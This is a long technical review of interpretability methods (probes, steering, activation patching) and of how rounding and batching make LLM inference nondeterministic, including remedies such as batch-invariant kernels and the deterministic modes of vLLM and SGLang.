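Patrawala and colleagues offer indirect evidence that models prepare information for later use. They cite an earlier finding that a model can use a newline token to plan the tokens that follow. In Llama-3.1-8B, they found that newlines, digits and punctuation were among the tokens with the most corrections between neighbouring layers. A newline averaged 12.4 corrections, compared with 7.6 for the word "sustainability". They suggest models gather information from the preceding text at such tokens, but did not test this directly.

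Comparing logits only at the first token of an answer can miss this kind of difference. Forced replay, which feeds the same full answer through the model in both conditions, gives the logits at every position of that answer. It still cannot rule out a difference that would appear only after a question the experiment did not ask, so an experiment on the password would need a follow-up question that names the employee.

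### Can the compensation ever be complete?

Nikolaou and colleagues prove that two different prompts have different last hidden states with probability one, at least in exact arithmetic. Their proof treats the squared distance between the two hidden states as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic (a strong form of smoothness), so it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set that random weights have probability zero of landing on. They rule out the first case by constructing one choice of weights for which the distance isn't zero. They then show that training by gradient descent keeps the probability of landing on that set at zero.

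Someone could still build an exception by hand, for instance by giving two tokens the same starting vector. The theorem also doesn't establish how far apart the hidden states are. Among 100,000 prompts, the closest two hidden states in Llama-3.1-8B were 0.001 apart after the first layer, 0.129 in the middle and 0.620 after the last. Nikolaou and colleagues also took the ten prompts with the closest hidden states, extended each with every token in the vocabulary, and found no identical hidden states among over 343 billion pairs in each of two small models. They also found none in three larger models after compressing the weights to eight or four bits.

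If two different prompts give bit-identical logits, rounding has almost certainly removed any remaining difference. The theorem does not cover runs in which a researcher overwrites an activation, because the new vector might not be one that any prompt can produce. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) explains that attention and normalisation can map different vectors to the same result, so a transformer is invertible only for a restricted set of inputs, such as actual text.

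### Correct answers the model does not write

The number of background objects doesn't affect whether a scene contains a blue sphere. Other researchers have looked for more relevant information, such as signs of the correct answer inside a model that writes a wrong one. Orgad and colleagues provided early evidence of such signs in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), where they used a probe to choose the best of 30 answers a model had generated.

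In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled test on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They asked about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Each model gave one greedy answer and 1,000 sampled answers to every question, and another language model marked them right or wrong. For 64% of the questions on average, the reference answer did not come up, so the researchers added it to the model's answers.

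They then scored every answer in several ways. Some scores used only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability of generating the answer, or of writing "True" when asked whether it was correct. Another came from a linear probe on the hidden state after the model had processed both the question and the answer. For each method, they calculated how often a right answer scored higher than a wrong one. The probe did best for every model and every type of question. On average, its result was 40% higher than that of the best output-based method, but the gap was 57% for Gemma-2-9B and 14% for Llama-3-8B.

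One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012, and it never wrote the reference answer, "Volvo Buses", in 1,000 samples. The probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first and "Volvo" second, ahead of all the wrong answers. Across the experiment, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong one on 9% of the questions even though the model had never generated it, so neither greedy text nor a thousand samples would reveal that ranking.

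The probe used hidden states from runs in which the researchers had supplied the answer, so the result does not show that "Volvo Buses" was already present in the activations when the model was about to write "BMW". Recognising a correct answer may be easier than producing one. The "True" score was also computed with the answer supplied, and it beat the other output-based scores in every setting. Using the probe to choose among the samples raised accuracy only modestly, from 21.2% for greedy decoding to 23.7%.

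### Whether the model uses what a probe finds

The main objection to probes is that they can find information the model never uses. Fedzechkina and colleagues acknowledge that probing measures whether information is available, not whether it has a causal role. Their probes estimated the number of background objects to within 0.6 on average, although that number was irrelevant to the question.

Injectivity makes the objection stronger. If the last hidden state identifies the whole prompt, a flexible enough probe with enough training data could in principle extract any property of the prompt from it. Success with a linear probe is more informative because it shows that the information is easy to extract, but it doesn't show that any later layer extracts it.

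To answer the objection, a researcher has to change the activation and see whether the output changes as predicted. If a probe has found a direction that separates right answers from wrong ones, she can steer the model by adding a multiple of that direction to the hidden state. The log-odds of the right answer should then rise more than when she adds a random vector of the same length. Gekhman and colleagues cite two studies in which steering made a model answer correctly where it had failed before.

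She can also remove the direction and see whether the right answer becomes less likely. If its probability doesn't change, the result is ambiguous, because later layers may have compensated. Steering can also give a misleading positive result if it pushes the model into states that never occur in ordinary runs. Patrawala and colleagues report that effective steering has needed values up to ten times a feature's normal maximum, and suggest that the corrections between layers may be one reason.

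### Activation patching

Activation patching avoids some of this artificiality by copying activations from one real run into another. For example, a patching experiment could use the two runs of the earlier lease question, where the log-odds of "Yes" against "No" were 3.0 without the added sentence about the landlord and 0.2 with it.

1. Run the original prompt and save the activation at one layer, say layer 15, at the last position.
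2. Run the prompt with the added sentence, but overwrite the activation at the same layer and position with the saved one.
3. Let the later layers compute as usual and read the logits.

Suppose the log-odds in the patched run are 1.6. The added sentence had lowered them by 2.8 and the patch raised them by 1.4, so the patch undid half the effect. Repeating this for other layers and positions shows which ones carry the sentence's effect. Patching the whole vector at the last position of the last layer always restores the original logits, because they depend only on that vector. The informative patches are those at earlier layers or those that copy only one component's output.

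The text would have shown none of this, since the answer is "Yes" in all three runs. Even when the text does change, it shows only whether the log-odds crossed zero, not how far they moved. On another clause, the same sentence might lower the log-odds from 1.0 to −1.8, changing the answer from "Yes" to "No". A patch that undid 60% of the effect would bring them to −0.12, and the answer would still be "No". One that undid 70% would bring them to 0.16, giving "Yes". Judged by the text alone, the first patch would seem to have no effect, while the second would seem to undo the sentence's effect completely.

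Researchers therefore score a patch by a number computed from the next-token logits. The standard example, given in *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), is the logit difference between a correct completion and a contrasting one. McGrath and colleagues, and Rushing and Nanda, instead tracked a single token's logit after subtracting the average of all the logits, so that a uniform shift would not count as an effect. Differences in probability are easier to interpret, but they shrink when the model is nearly certain. If the log-odds fall from 10 to 7, the probability falls only from 99.995% to 99.91%.

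Patching shows that an activation can change the output under particular conditions, and the results depend on the second prompt. Zhang and colleagues cite studies in which researchers found different components for the same task when they used different contrasting prompts. Self-repair can also make a component look less important than it is. To check the software, researchers can patch a run with its own activations, which should leave every logit exactly the same.

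### When activations are worth saving

Activations add nothing to the full logits for measuring how a change to the prompt affected the next-token distribution. They can add information when the researcher has only a few logits. In the image experiment, colour accuracy was 0.48 from the 20 largest logits and 0.85 from the hidden states. Researchers can save space by storing the final vector instead of the full logits, since its 4,096 numbers are enough to recompute all 128,000 logits with the same program and number format as the original run.

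Activations from earlier layers are worth saving when a researcher wants to know where in the model an effect arises, or has a specific hypothesis about information that the answer doesn't reveal. For example, she might suspect that the model represents the person asking as a landlord even when the logits for its answer barely change. A probe could test whether the activations contain that information, and patching or steering could test whether it affects later answers. She should choose the layers and positions in advance, because activations take up much more space than text.

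Saving activations just to show that two prompts produce different ones is not worthwhile. Even the same prompt can produce different activations on two set-ups, because rounding errors can grow from layer to layer. A difference between conditions should be compared with the difference between repeated runs of one condition.

Saved activations need the same protection as the prompts they came from. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote an algorithm that reconstructs a prompt from one layer's hidden states at all positions. It works through the prompt one position at a time, trying candidate tokens until the computed state matches the saved one. In a test on GPT-2 Small, it recovered every token of 100 prompts, each 20 tokens long.

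## Where numerical differences between runs come from, and how to remove them

Every logit comes from long sums. In Llama-3.1-8B, each logit is itself the sum of 4,096 products. Because of rounding, the total can depend on the order of the additions, and a server may use a different order each time it runs the same prompt.

### A sum that depends on its order

Yuan and colleagues give an example with 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0. Neighbouring BF16 numbers just above 1 are 0.0078 apart, so any total between 1 and about 1.0039 rounds down to 1.

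- **Small numbers first.** 0.0016 + 0.0027 is 0.0043. Adding 1.0 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078.
- **Large number early.** 0.0016 + 1.0 is 1.0016, which rounds to 1.0. Adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which rounds to 1.0 again.

FP32 gives the same result in both orders here, but with 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2, its two results differ by one rounding step.

A longer sum can have many different totals, depending on the order of addition. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article by Horace He for the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, adds eight numbers in 10,000 random orders. Their exact sum is zero, but the computed sums have 102 different values, all within 10⁻¹⁶ of zero.

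### From server load to rounding

A kernel is a low-level program that carries out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on the processor. A graphics processor (GPU) has many cores working at once, and the kernel divides the additions among them. To keep the cores busy, a server processes several requests together as a batch. The other users' requests can then affect the rounding in four steps:

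1. The load on the server sets the batch size.
2. The batch size determines whether there are enough separate sums to give every core whole ones.
3. If there are too few, the kernel splits each sum among several cores and then adds their partial totals.
4. The split changes which numbers the cores add together first, and so where rounding occurs.

Suppose a kernel adds 1.0, 0.003, 0.003 and 0.003 in BF16. A single core adding from left to right rounds away each 0.003 and gets 1.0. If two cores add two numbers each, their partial totals are 1.0 and 0.006, which add up to 1.0078 after rounding. Real kernels usually keep running totals in FP32 and round to BF16 only when they store the result, so the order of addition changes the result less often, but the model computes over a million such sums for every token.

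Thinking Machines Lab's article explains how this happens in the three kinds of operation that contain long sums.

**Normalisation** rescales a vector using the sum of its squared entries. In a large batch, each core can handle a whole vector. That would leave some cores idle in a small batch, so a fast kernel splits each vector's sum across cores.

**Matrix multiplication** kernels divide the output into tiles and give each tile to a core. An output of 1,024 by 1,024 numbers makes only 64 tiles of 128 by 128, too few to fill the GPU, so the kernel may split the sums as well. GPUs also have special instructions for multiplying blocks of different sizes, which can add in different orders. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the first row of a matrix by a second matrix, once alone and once with the other 2,047 rows. In exact arithmetic, the results for that row would have been identical, but they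 differed by up to 1,669. The test exaggerates the effect because each result was the sum of 4,096 products as large as a million. Wu and Xu found a much smaller change in a real model's logits when they compared batch sizes.

**Attention** adds up values from all earlier positions. When a model generates one token at a time, each request has only one new position to process, so kernels usually split the earlier positions among cores. A kernel might split 1,000 positions into four groups of 250 when the batch is small and into fewer groups when it is large.

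The order of additions in attention also depends on how the server divides up a request over time. In an example from *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a server that processes 100 tokens at once and then generates 50 one by one groups the sums differently from a server that processes all 150 at once. Servers often keep the keys and values of recent prompts and reuse them when another prompt starts the same way, so a prompt's second run can differ from its first even on an idle machine.

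Forced replay has the same problem, because it processes the whole text in one pass, while the model originally generated it token by token. Xin and colleagues found that when a training program recomputed the logprobs of generated text, only 1.0% to 47.7% of tokens had logprobs that matched bit for bit. A replay can therefore give slightly different logits from the original run, even with the same model and tokens.

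Fixing the order inside each kernel isn't always enough, since the serving software may choose different kernels based on batch size. Xin and colleagues found that two settings of one attention kernel gave different results for 31 of 32 logprobs, while 18 settings of another kernel agreed exactly. They could not predict this from the source code and had to measure it.

These differences sometimes change the answer. Xin and colleagues changed only the load on SGLang, another widely used serving engine, and got different answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) report that 2 of 188 requests for a function call produced a different call when the batch shape changed.

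### Number format, processor type and number of processors

The number format determines how much each change of order matters. Yuan and colleagues measured the top token's probability for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on competition mathematics problems. On NVIDIA's A100 GPU, the average standard deviation across set-ups was 0.0039 in BF16 and 0.00055 in FP16. On NVIDIA's L40S, it was 0.0036 and 0.00051. The standard deviation was therefore about seven times as large in BF16 as in FP16, but differed by only about 8% between the two GPUs.

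However, those figures measure how much the results on each type of GPU varied with batch size and the number of GPUs, not how far the logits move when a researcher switches from one type to the other. Different types of GPU have different numbers of cores and different instructions, so the same software can add numbers in a different order on each.

Large models often run on several GPUs, with each holding part of every weight matrix. For some matrices, each GPU computes complete sums, but for others it computes only part of each sum, and the GPUs then add their partial sums together. According to *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025), the last projection in attention and the last one in the MLP require this extra addition. Moving from two GPUs to four splits these sums into four parts instead of two, which can change the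 rounding.

Using more GPUs did not consistently increase variation in Yuan and colleagues' measurements, though they had expected it to. On the L40S, the top token's probability usually varied more with four GPUs than with two, but on the A100 it often varied less.

### The dispute over the cause

Yuan and colleagues say the order of additions changes because of thread scheduling, the order in which the processor happens to run its parallel tasks. Thinking Machines Lab quotes their explanation and argues that it misses the main cause.

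Thread timing can matter if a kernel uses atomic adds, where each core adds its result to a shared total as soon as it finishes. The order of the additions then depends on which core finishes first, so the same calculation can give different results. But Thinking Machines Lab argues that the kernels that take a language model from tokens to logits typically combine partial totals in a fixed order, even if the cores finish in a different one. To demonstrate this, the lab repeated one BF16 matrix multiplication 1,000 times and got identical bits every time.

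On this account, a server would reproduce its results exactly if it received the same requests in the same batches. A user sees variation because other people's requests change the batch.

Thinking Machines Lab then tested a full model, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507. At temperature zero, the model generated 1,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each to "Tell me about Richard Feynman". There were 80 different texts, and the most common appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, where they give Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and the other 8 with "New York City". When the company switched to batch-invariant kernels, which give a request bitwise-identical results whatever else is in the batch, all 1,000 answers were identical.

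This test used only one prompt, and it doesn't separate the two explanations by itself, because the new kernels would also have removed any effect of thread timing. The repeated multiplication is more direct evidence. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the kernels used to compute logits don't use atomic adds. Wu and Xu's reruns and Du and colleagues' repeated runs were identical to the last bit, as the load explanation predicts. Yuan and colleagues' experiment doesn't separate the explanations either, because they varied the GPU type, GPU count and batch size, all of which can change the order of additions without any randomness in the threads.

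Qi and colleagues found an exception, however, when they ran Qwen3-8B repeatedly on one prompt, alone in its batch, on an H100 GPU. With the default attention kernel from NVIDIA's cuDNN library, the text varied between runs. At token 280, one logit changed from 24.625 to 24.5, a single BF16 step, which reversed the order of the top two tokens. Every run matched after they disabled that kernel, but they did not identify what in it caused the variation.

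vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, a page of the engine's documentation, describes another exception. To make results repeatable, vLLM has to replace atomic adds in its code for LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that customise a model.

Load is therefore the better-supported explanation for most of the variation, but exact repetition still needs testing on each installation. A researcher can detect unstable kernels by rerunning a prompt on an idle machine, but testing whether load affects the result requires varying the other requests in the batch.

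### What the remedies guarantee

**Batch-invariant kernels** split every sum the same way at any batch size. For normalisation, one core always handles a whole vector. The matrix multiplication kernel always uses the same tile size and instruction, which made it about 20% slower than NVIDIA's standard library in Thinking Machines Lab's test. The attention kernel fixes the number of positions in each group instead of the number of groups, so it always splits 1,000 positions into three groups of 256 and one of 232.

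Thinking Machines Lab timed 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each from Qwen3-8B on one GPU. Standard vLLM took 26 seconds, the first batch-invariant version took 55, and a batch-invariant version with an improved attention kernel took 42. The batch-invariant versions calculate in a fixed order, so the server always makes the same rounding errors for a given prompt, though this order is no more accurate than others.

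**FP32 computation** doesn't stop the order of operations from varying, but it makes the errors much smaller, because each rounding step is 65,536 times smaller than in BF16. Changes of order can still alter an occasional answer, and a small share of Yuan and colleagues' FP32 answers did diverge. They say FP32 takes about twice the memory and time of BF16.

LayerCast stores the weights in BF16 and converts each matrix to FP32 just before using it. This takes 34% less memory than full FP32, with nearly the same stability. It still does all its arithmetic in FP32, so its main saving is memory. Both FP32 and LayerCast can give different logits from the BF16 version of the model that people use, which matters if the experiment is about that version.

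**Fixed batches** make ordinary kernels repeatable by always giving them inputs of the same shape. Gond and colleagues note that most kernels treat every row of a batch alike, so a request's result changes with the size of the batch but not with the request's place in it. *CoRun* (2026) uses this property to get repeatable results from fast kernels that are not batch-invariant. It processes each prompt separately, then generates tokens in batches padded to a fixed size. Qi and colleagues tested their own version of this method, and it took more than three times as long as ordinary batching. Their alternative, BlockLock, processes prompts together but always gives the protected request the same row width and position. Its faster version added less than 1% to the time.

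**Replay and rollback**, the method used in LLM-42, generates tokens as usual, then checks them by replaying short stretches in a fixed shape. If a token doesn't match, the system goes back to the last matching one and continues from there. More than half of the requests needed no correction. The method guarantees only that the tokens repeat, so a researcher who also wants repeatable logprobs would have to take them from the replay.

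| Remedy | What it guarantees | What can still change the logits | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant kernels | The same logits whatever else is in the batch | Different GPU type, GPU count or software | 42 seconds against 26 |
| FP32 | No exact guarantee, but much smaller differences | Any change in the order of additions | About twice the time and memory of BF16 |
| LayerCast | As for FP32 | As for FP32 | 34% less memory than FP32 |
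| Fixed batches (BlockLock) | The same logits when the other requests change | Different batch size, shape, GPU or software | 0.5% to 0.8% more time than ordinary batching |
| Replay and rollback (LLM-42) | The same tokens on a fixed set-up | Load, in the first pass | Depends on how many requests need it |

### The deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang

Both engines now offer modes based on batch-invariant kernels. In vLLM, setting the environment variable `VLLM_BATCH_INVARIANT` to 1 turns on the mode, which is still in beta. It originally required an NVIDIA H100 or newer, according to an earlier version of vLLM's page, but now also supports GPUs from the A100's generation and some from AMD and Intel. In SGLang, the option is `--enable-deterministic-inference`. According to SGLang's *Deterministic Inference*, it works with three attention programs, but one of them can't reuse the keys and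 values of earlier prompts in this mode.

Estimates of the slowdown vary widely:

- LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average of 34% for SGLang's two faster attention programs. LMSYS, which develops SGLang, timed jobs of 256 requests to an 8-billion-parameter model on one GPU.
- Gond and colleagues had SGLang generate 11 answers at once, only one of which needed to be repeatable. Turning the mode on for the whole batch cut the output from 931 tokens a second to about 415.
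- Xin and colleagues ran two larger models on four GPUs under various loads. The time per output token was 1.59 to 6.34 times the usual in SGLang's mode and 2.83 to 10.3 times in vLLM's.

The last two groups were proposing alternatives, so they had reason to choose demanding tests. The large slowdowns also don't seem inevitable. Xin and colleagues' own system, Detent, keeps the faster kernels but stops the batch size from affecting which kernel the server chooses. It took 1.04 to 1.17 times the usual time. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) claims minimal overhead for its own batch-invariant kernels.

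Neither engine guarantees bitwise-identical results across different types of GPU. Thinking Machines Lab warns that even its simple matrix example may give a different value on another GPU or version of PyTorch. Results can also depend on the number of GPUs. In 2025, LMSYS could guarantee repeatable results only on one or two GPUs, because two partial totals give the same sum in either order but three or more may not. vLLM now fixes the order in which several GPUs add their totals, which helps when repeating a run on the same number of GPUs. Matching a run on four GPUs to a run on two would also require kernels that add in the same order however many GPUs share the work.

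The modes can also have bugs. In *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`*, the developer monishver11 describes a test in which two decoding methods should have produced the same text. With vLLM's batch-invariant mode on, the test failed intermittently on L4 GPUs but passed on other hardware.

A researcher can check her own server by sending one prompt alone, then alongside short prompts, then alongside long ones. LMSYS ran similar tests 50 times each on Qwen3-8B. Ordinary SGLang produced as many as 18 different outputs for one prompt, while its deterministic mode always produced one. She should compare the logits as well as the text.

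### Background temperature

Researchers who use a hosted model usually can't choose its kernels or control its load. Messina and Scotta (2026), in *Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models*, propose a measure of how much the text still varies. It is the temperature at which a perfectly repeatable system would show as much variation as the real one does at temperature zero. They write this as

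T_bg = E[Tₙ(I)],

where I stands for the conditions on the server, such as load and hardware, Tₙ(I) is the equivalent temperature under those conditions, and E is the average over conditions.

They couldn't run a perfect version of a hosted model, so they used a small local model as a reference. In their main test, they sampled 32 answers of at most 32 tokens from SmolLM3-3B to each of 200 TruthfulQA questions, at temperatures from 0 to 1. For every question, they recorded the share of answers that matched the most common one. They then did the same with 100 temperature-zero answers per question from OpenAI's gpt-4.1-nano and looked for the reference temperature with the most similar distribution of shares.

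The best match was at 0.05, or 0.10 with Llama-3.2-3B as the reference, so they report the average, 0.075. Using only 30 questions per model, they estimated 0.065 for gemini-2.0-flash, 0.015 for grok-3-mini and 0 for claude-sonnet-4.

At a temperature of 0.05, a decoder choosing between two tokens would pick the runner-up 27% of the time if the logit margin were 0.05, and less than 1% of the time if it were 0.25. Sampling at this temperature therefore mostly affects near-ties, as rounding errors do. But sampling makes a new random choice at each token, while rounding errors repeat when the same batch is run again.

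The estimates are rough, because changing the reference model doubled one of them. An estimate of zero means only that the short answers always matched. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, all 1,000 answers were identical for their first 102 tokens, so limiting them to 32 tokens would also have given a background temperature of zero.

Background temperature also includes variation from causes other than rounding. One is silent model updates, which the economist Lars Vilhuber points out can happen even at temperature zero. Two servers with the same background temperature could therefore vary for different reasons.

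### What repeatability does not show

Suppose the researcher from the lease example moves her experiment to a batch-invariant server and runs each prompt 1,000 times. All 2,000 answers are "Yes". The repeats show that her server is stable, but she cannot tell from the text that the added sentence lowered the log-odds from 3.0 to 0.2.

Repeatability can also make a difference caused by rounding look more convincingly like an effect of changing the prompt. In her ambiguous clause, rounding alone gave "Yes" for one prompt and "No" for the other. On an ordinary server, repeated runs under different loads might have produced both answers to each prompt, showing her that the result was a near-tie. On the repeatable server, the original prompt could give "Yes" 1,000 times and the altered one "No" 1,000 times. More repeats would not reveal the near-tie, because each prompt would have the same rounding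 error every time.

She could see the near-tie in the logits after running each prompt once. Batch invariance makes the logits easier to interpret because it rules out a change in load as the cause of a difference between the two prompts. Part of that difference may still come from rounding, since the two prompts contain different numbers, which the kernels round differently.

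## How a small numerical difference becomes a different text

A rounding difference changes the text only at a step where it changes which token has the highest logit. The model then continues from a different token, and the two answers can differ in reasoning, length and conclusion.

### One flip, from rounding to text

In BF16, a logit between 20.0 and 20.125 rounds up only if it is above 20.0625. Suppose one token's logit is 20.06 before rounding and another's is 20.00. Both become 20.0, and the tie-breaking rule picks the token. If a different order of addition had made the higher logit 0.01 larger, at 20.07, it would have rounded to 20.125, and its token would have won by 0.125.

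Yuan and colleagues published the probabilities for a flip between "know" and "have", where something similar seems to have happened. In the run that wrote "know", the gap between the two logits, which equals the log-odds, was ln(49.75/43.91) = 0.125, exactly one BF16 step. In the run that wrote "have", the gap was only 0.0002, so the stored logits were almost certainly tied. The lead of "know" over each of the three less likely tokens in the published lists also shrank, by 0.124 to 0.129. The simplest explanation is that the logit of "know" fell by one BF16 step relative to the others.

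Until the two runs first choose different tokens, greedy decoding discards most of the numerical difference between them. Each time they choose the same token, they start the next step from bit-identical embeddings, and only the stored keys and values of earlier positions carry rounding errors forward. Once they choose different tokens, they start the next step from different embeddings, and every later position can attend to the keys and values of the token its own run chose.

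Du and colleagues tested how much the stored keys and values contribute to the divergence. For the 59 TinyLlama prompts on which BF16 and FP16 gave different texts, they took the context up to the first divergence and recomputed it from scratch in each format. The two formats still produced different tokens on 34 prompts but the same token on the other 25, where the flip must have depended on rounding errors stored during generation. They also swapped the two formats' stored keys and values at the diverging step. This switched the BF16 run to the FP16 token on 47.5% of the prompts and the FP16 run to the BF16 token on 35.6%.

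### How often the texts diverge

A small chance that the top token changes at each step adds up over a long answer. In Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's batch test, the top token changed at about 0.19% of positions. If every step had that chance independently, 39% of 256-token answers and 85% of 1,000-token answers would contain at least one such change.

Yuan and colleagues measured divergence in much longer answers. They ran four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on five sets of mathematics and programming problems. Two of the models were reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. The 12 set-ups combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gave at least two different texts for over 90% of the problems in BF16, but for only 2.2% in FP32. Divergences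 in the more precise formats also typically came much later in the text.

The table shows how much accuracy and length varied across the 12 set-ups. The accuracy figures are standard deviations in percentage points. For length, Yuan and colleagues calculated the standard deviation in tokens for each problem, then averaged over the problems. AIME'24 is a set of 30 difficult competition problems.

| Model and benchmark | Accuracy, BF16 | Accuracy, FP16 | Accuracy, FP32 | Length, BF16 | Length, FP16 | Length, FP32 |
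|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, AIME'24 | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 9,190 | 5,990 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH500 | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 | 2,774 | 2,090 | 139 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AIME'24 | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 211 | 48 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MATH500 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0 | 53 | 15 | 0 |

Each AIME'24 problem is worth 3.3 percentage points, so a standard deviation of 9.15 points is about three problems. On MATH500, accuracy varied by only about one point even though most of the texts diverged, because many different texts reach the same answer and some gains offset losses. The reasoning models could write up to 32,768 tokens and the others only 2,048, which partly explains why the reasoning models' output lengths varied more. Results usually varied less in FP16 than in BF16, but with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the other reasoning model, AIME'24 accuracy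 varied by 6.00 points in FP16 and 4.60 in BF16.

Yuan and colleagues found that the probability of the top token already varied between set-ups before the first divergence, which is their most important finding for anyone who judges runs by their text. In the BF16 tests on competition problems described earlier, the standard deviation of this probability averaged almost 0.004. If two tokens each have a probability near one half, a change of 0.004 corresponds to a change of about 0.016 in the margin. Changes at close steps may be larger, because the average includes many positions where the top token's probability is near 1 and can hardly move. The computations differed throughout, even where two texts matched for the first few hundred tokens, and the difference appeared in the text only when the model reached a close enough choice.

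Changing the number format has a similar effect on the text. Du and colleagues compared BF16 with FP16 and found that, for models other than Qwen, the median first divergence came 34 to 50 tokens into the answer. For 24 of the 59 TinyLlama prompts whose answers diverged, the two answers also differed in length, in one case by 236 tokens.

The total score can hide these changes. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct solved 27 of 100 school mathematics problems in BF16 and 28 in FP16, but it solved 9 only in BF16 and 10 only in FP16, so 19% of its answers changed between right and wrong. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct solved 66% of the problems when given its standard chat format, and only 2% of its answers changed in this way.

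Longer answers did not diverge more often in Du and colleagues' test, which seems to contradict the arithmetic above. On 50 MATH500 problems, where answers averaged about 430 to 610 tokens, the share of identical texts was 44% for TinyLlama and 30% for Llama-3.2-3B. On the school problems, where answers averaged about 170 tokens, the shares were 41% and 31%. One possible reason is that the risk varies greatly between prompts, so the answers most likely to diverge do so early and the rest may never reach a near-tie. However, the sample was small and the problems were different. Yuan and colleagues cite earlier work in which longer outputs were less consistent, and their own reasoning models wrote far longer answers than Du and colleagues allowed.

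### Repairing near-ties at the last step

Du and colleagues also tried to make BF16 and FP16 produce the same text. If the margin at a step is below 0.001, the program recomputes the final projection in FP32 from the same hidden vector and takes the top token from the new logits. It did this at about 1% of the steps, which added less than 4% to the running time. The table shows the share of 100 school mathematics problems on which the two formats gave identical texts on an NVIDIA A10G processor.

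| Model | Ordinary decoding | With FP32 recomputation at near-ties |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 31% | 67% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 41% | 63% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 34% | 44% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 51% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 18% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0% | 0% |

The headline gain of 22 to 36 percentage points applies only to the first two models in the table. The gain also depends on the hardware. TinyLlama gained 21 points on NVIDIA's L4 and 12 on the A100. Qwen2.5-3B gained 20 points on the L4, 14 on the A100 and 3 on the A10G.

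The repair works only partially. Of the 59 TinyLlama prompts that diverged, 30 had margins below 0.001 at the first divergence, and recomputing the logits made the texts identical on 22 of these. The program did not recompute the logits at that point for the other 29 because their margins were larger.

Rounding the logits into bins 0.001 wide was meant to make near-equal values count as ties in both formats, but it had no effect. Adjacent FP16 values between 16 and 32 are 0.016 apart, so two different FP16 logits in this range can never share a bin, even if their BF16 versions are tied.

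In a separate test with TinyLlama, the gain fell from 17 points for one prompt at a time to 7 points for batches of two or four and zero for batches of eight. Larger internal differences don't seem to explain why the gain disappeared. The hidden states differed by 1.27% of their length between batch sizes of one and eight, compared with 1.05% between BF16 and FP16. Du and colleagues attribute the loss to the new order of additions, which puts the run on another path instead of bringing the two existing paths together.

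The repair also failed when one run rounded the inputs to every matrix multiplication to eight bits. Only 10% of the texts were then identical, and recomputing the projection raised that share by one percentage point.

### Where the difference grows

Du and colleagues conclude from the repair and several other tests that rounding errors turn into flips at the final projection. Other researchers have put more weight on the earlier layers or on chaos, in which tiny differences grow exponentially. Zhu, Thai and colleagues (*Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference*, 2026) traced rounding errors through the layers of five models. Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (*Numerical Instability and Chaos*, 2026) added tiny vectors to a prompt's embeddings. Jaca, Török and Benedek (*Chaos in reason*, 2026) also perturbed the embeddings but tracked the generated answers. Jones (*Chaos and bifurcations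 in continuous language-model feedback*, 2026) studied a loop that feeds probabilities, instead of single tokens, back into the model.

| Study | What differed between runs | What the researchers measured | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Number format (BF16 or FP16) | Hidden states, logits and text | The same up to the first divergence |
| Zhu and colleagues | Number format (16-bit or FP32) | Error after each layer, and changed answers to medical questions | The same throughout, by forced replay |
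| Islam and colleagues | Prompt embeddings, often by less than a billionth | Final hidden state and top two logits at the end of the prompt | The same prompt, with no generated text |
| Jaca and colleagues | Prompt embeddings, by random vectors of a fixed length | Hidden states and text during generation | Free to diverge |
| Jones | Grouping of requests into batches | Text and states of the feedback loop | An average of token embeddings |

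The clearest disagreement is between Du and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues. Du and colleagues estimate that the final projection contributes about 97.6% of the difference between TinyLlama's BF16 and FP16 logits, and the 22 layers before it only 2.4%. They support this by applying the projection to hidden states from intermediate layers. On the diverging prompts, the two formats had the same top token at least 93% of the time at each layer they list before the last, but only 76% of the time at the end. But the 76% figure reflects both the last layer and the final projection, so it doesn't show how much each contributes.

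Another of their tests fits the estimate poorly. They patched FP16 hidden states into the BF16 run on the 34 prompts whose flips persisted when they recomputed the step from scratch. Patching the output of any one of the first 21 layers switched the run to the FP16 token on about 36% of prompts. The figure rose to 65% when they patched after the last layer, and to 71% when they patched after the final rescaling, which left only the projection to run in BF16. If the projection had caused nearly all of the difference, patching the vector it receives would rarely have changed the token.

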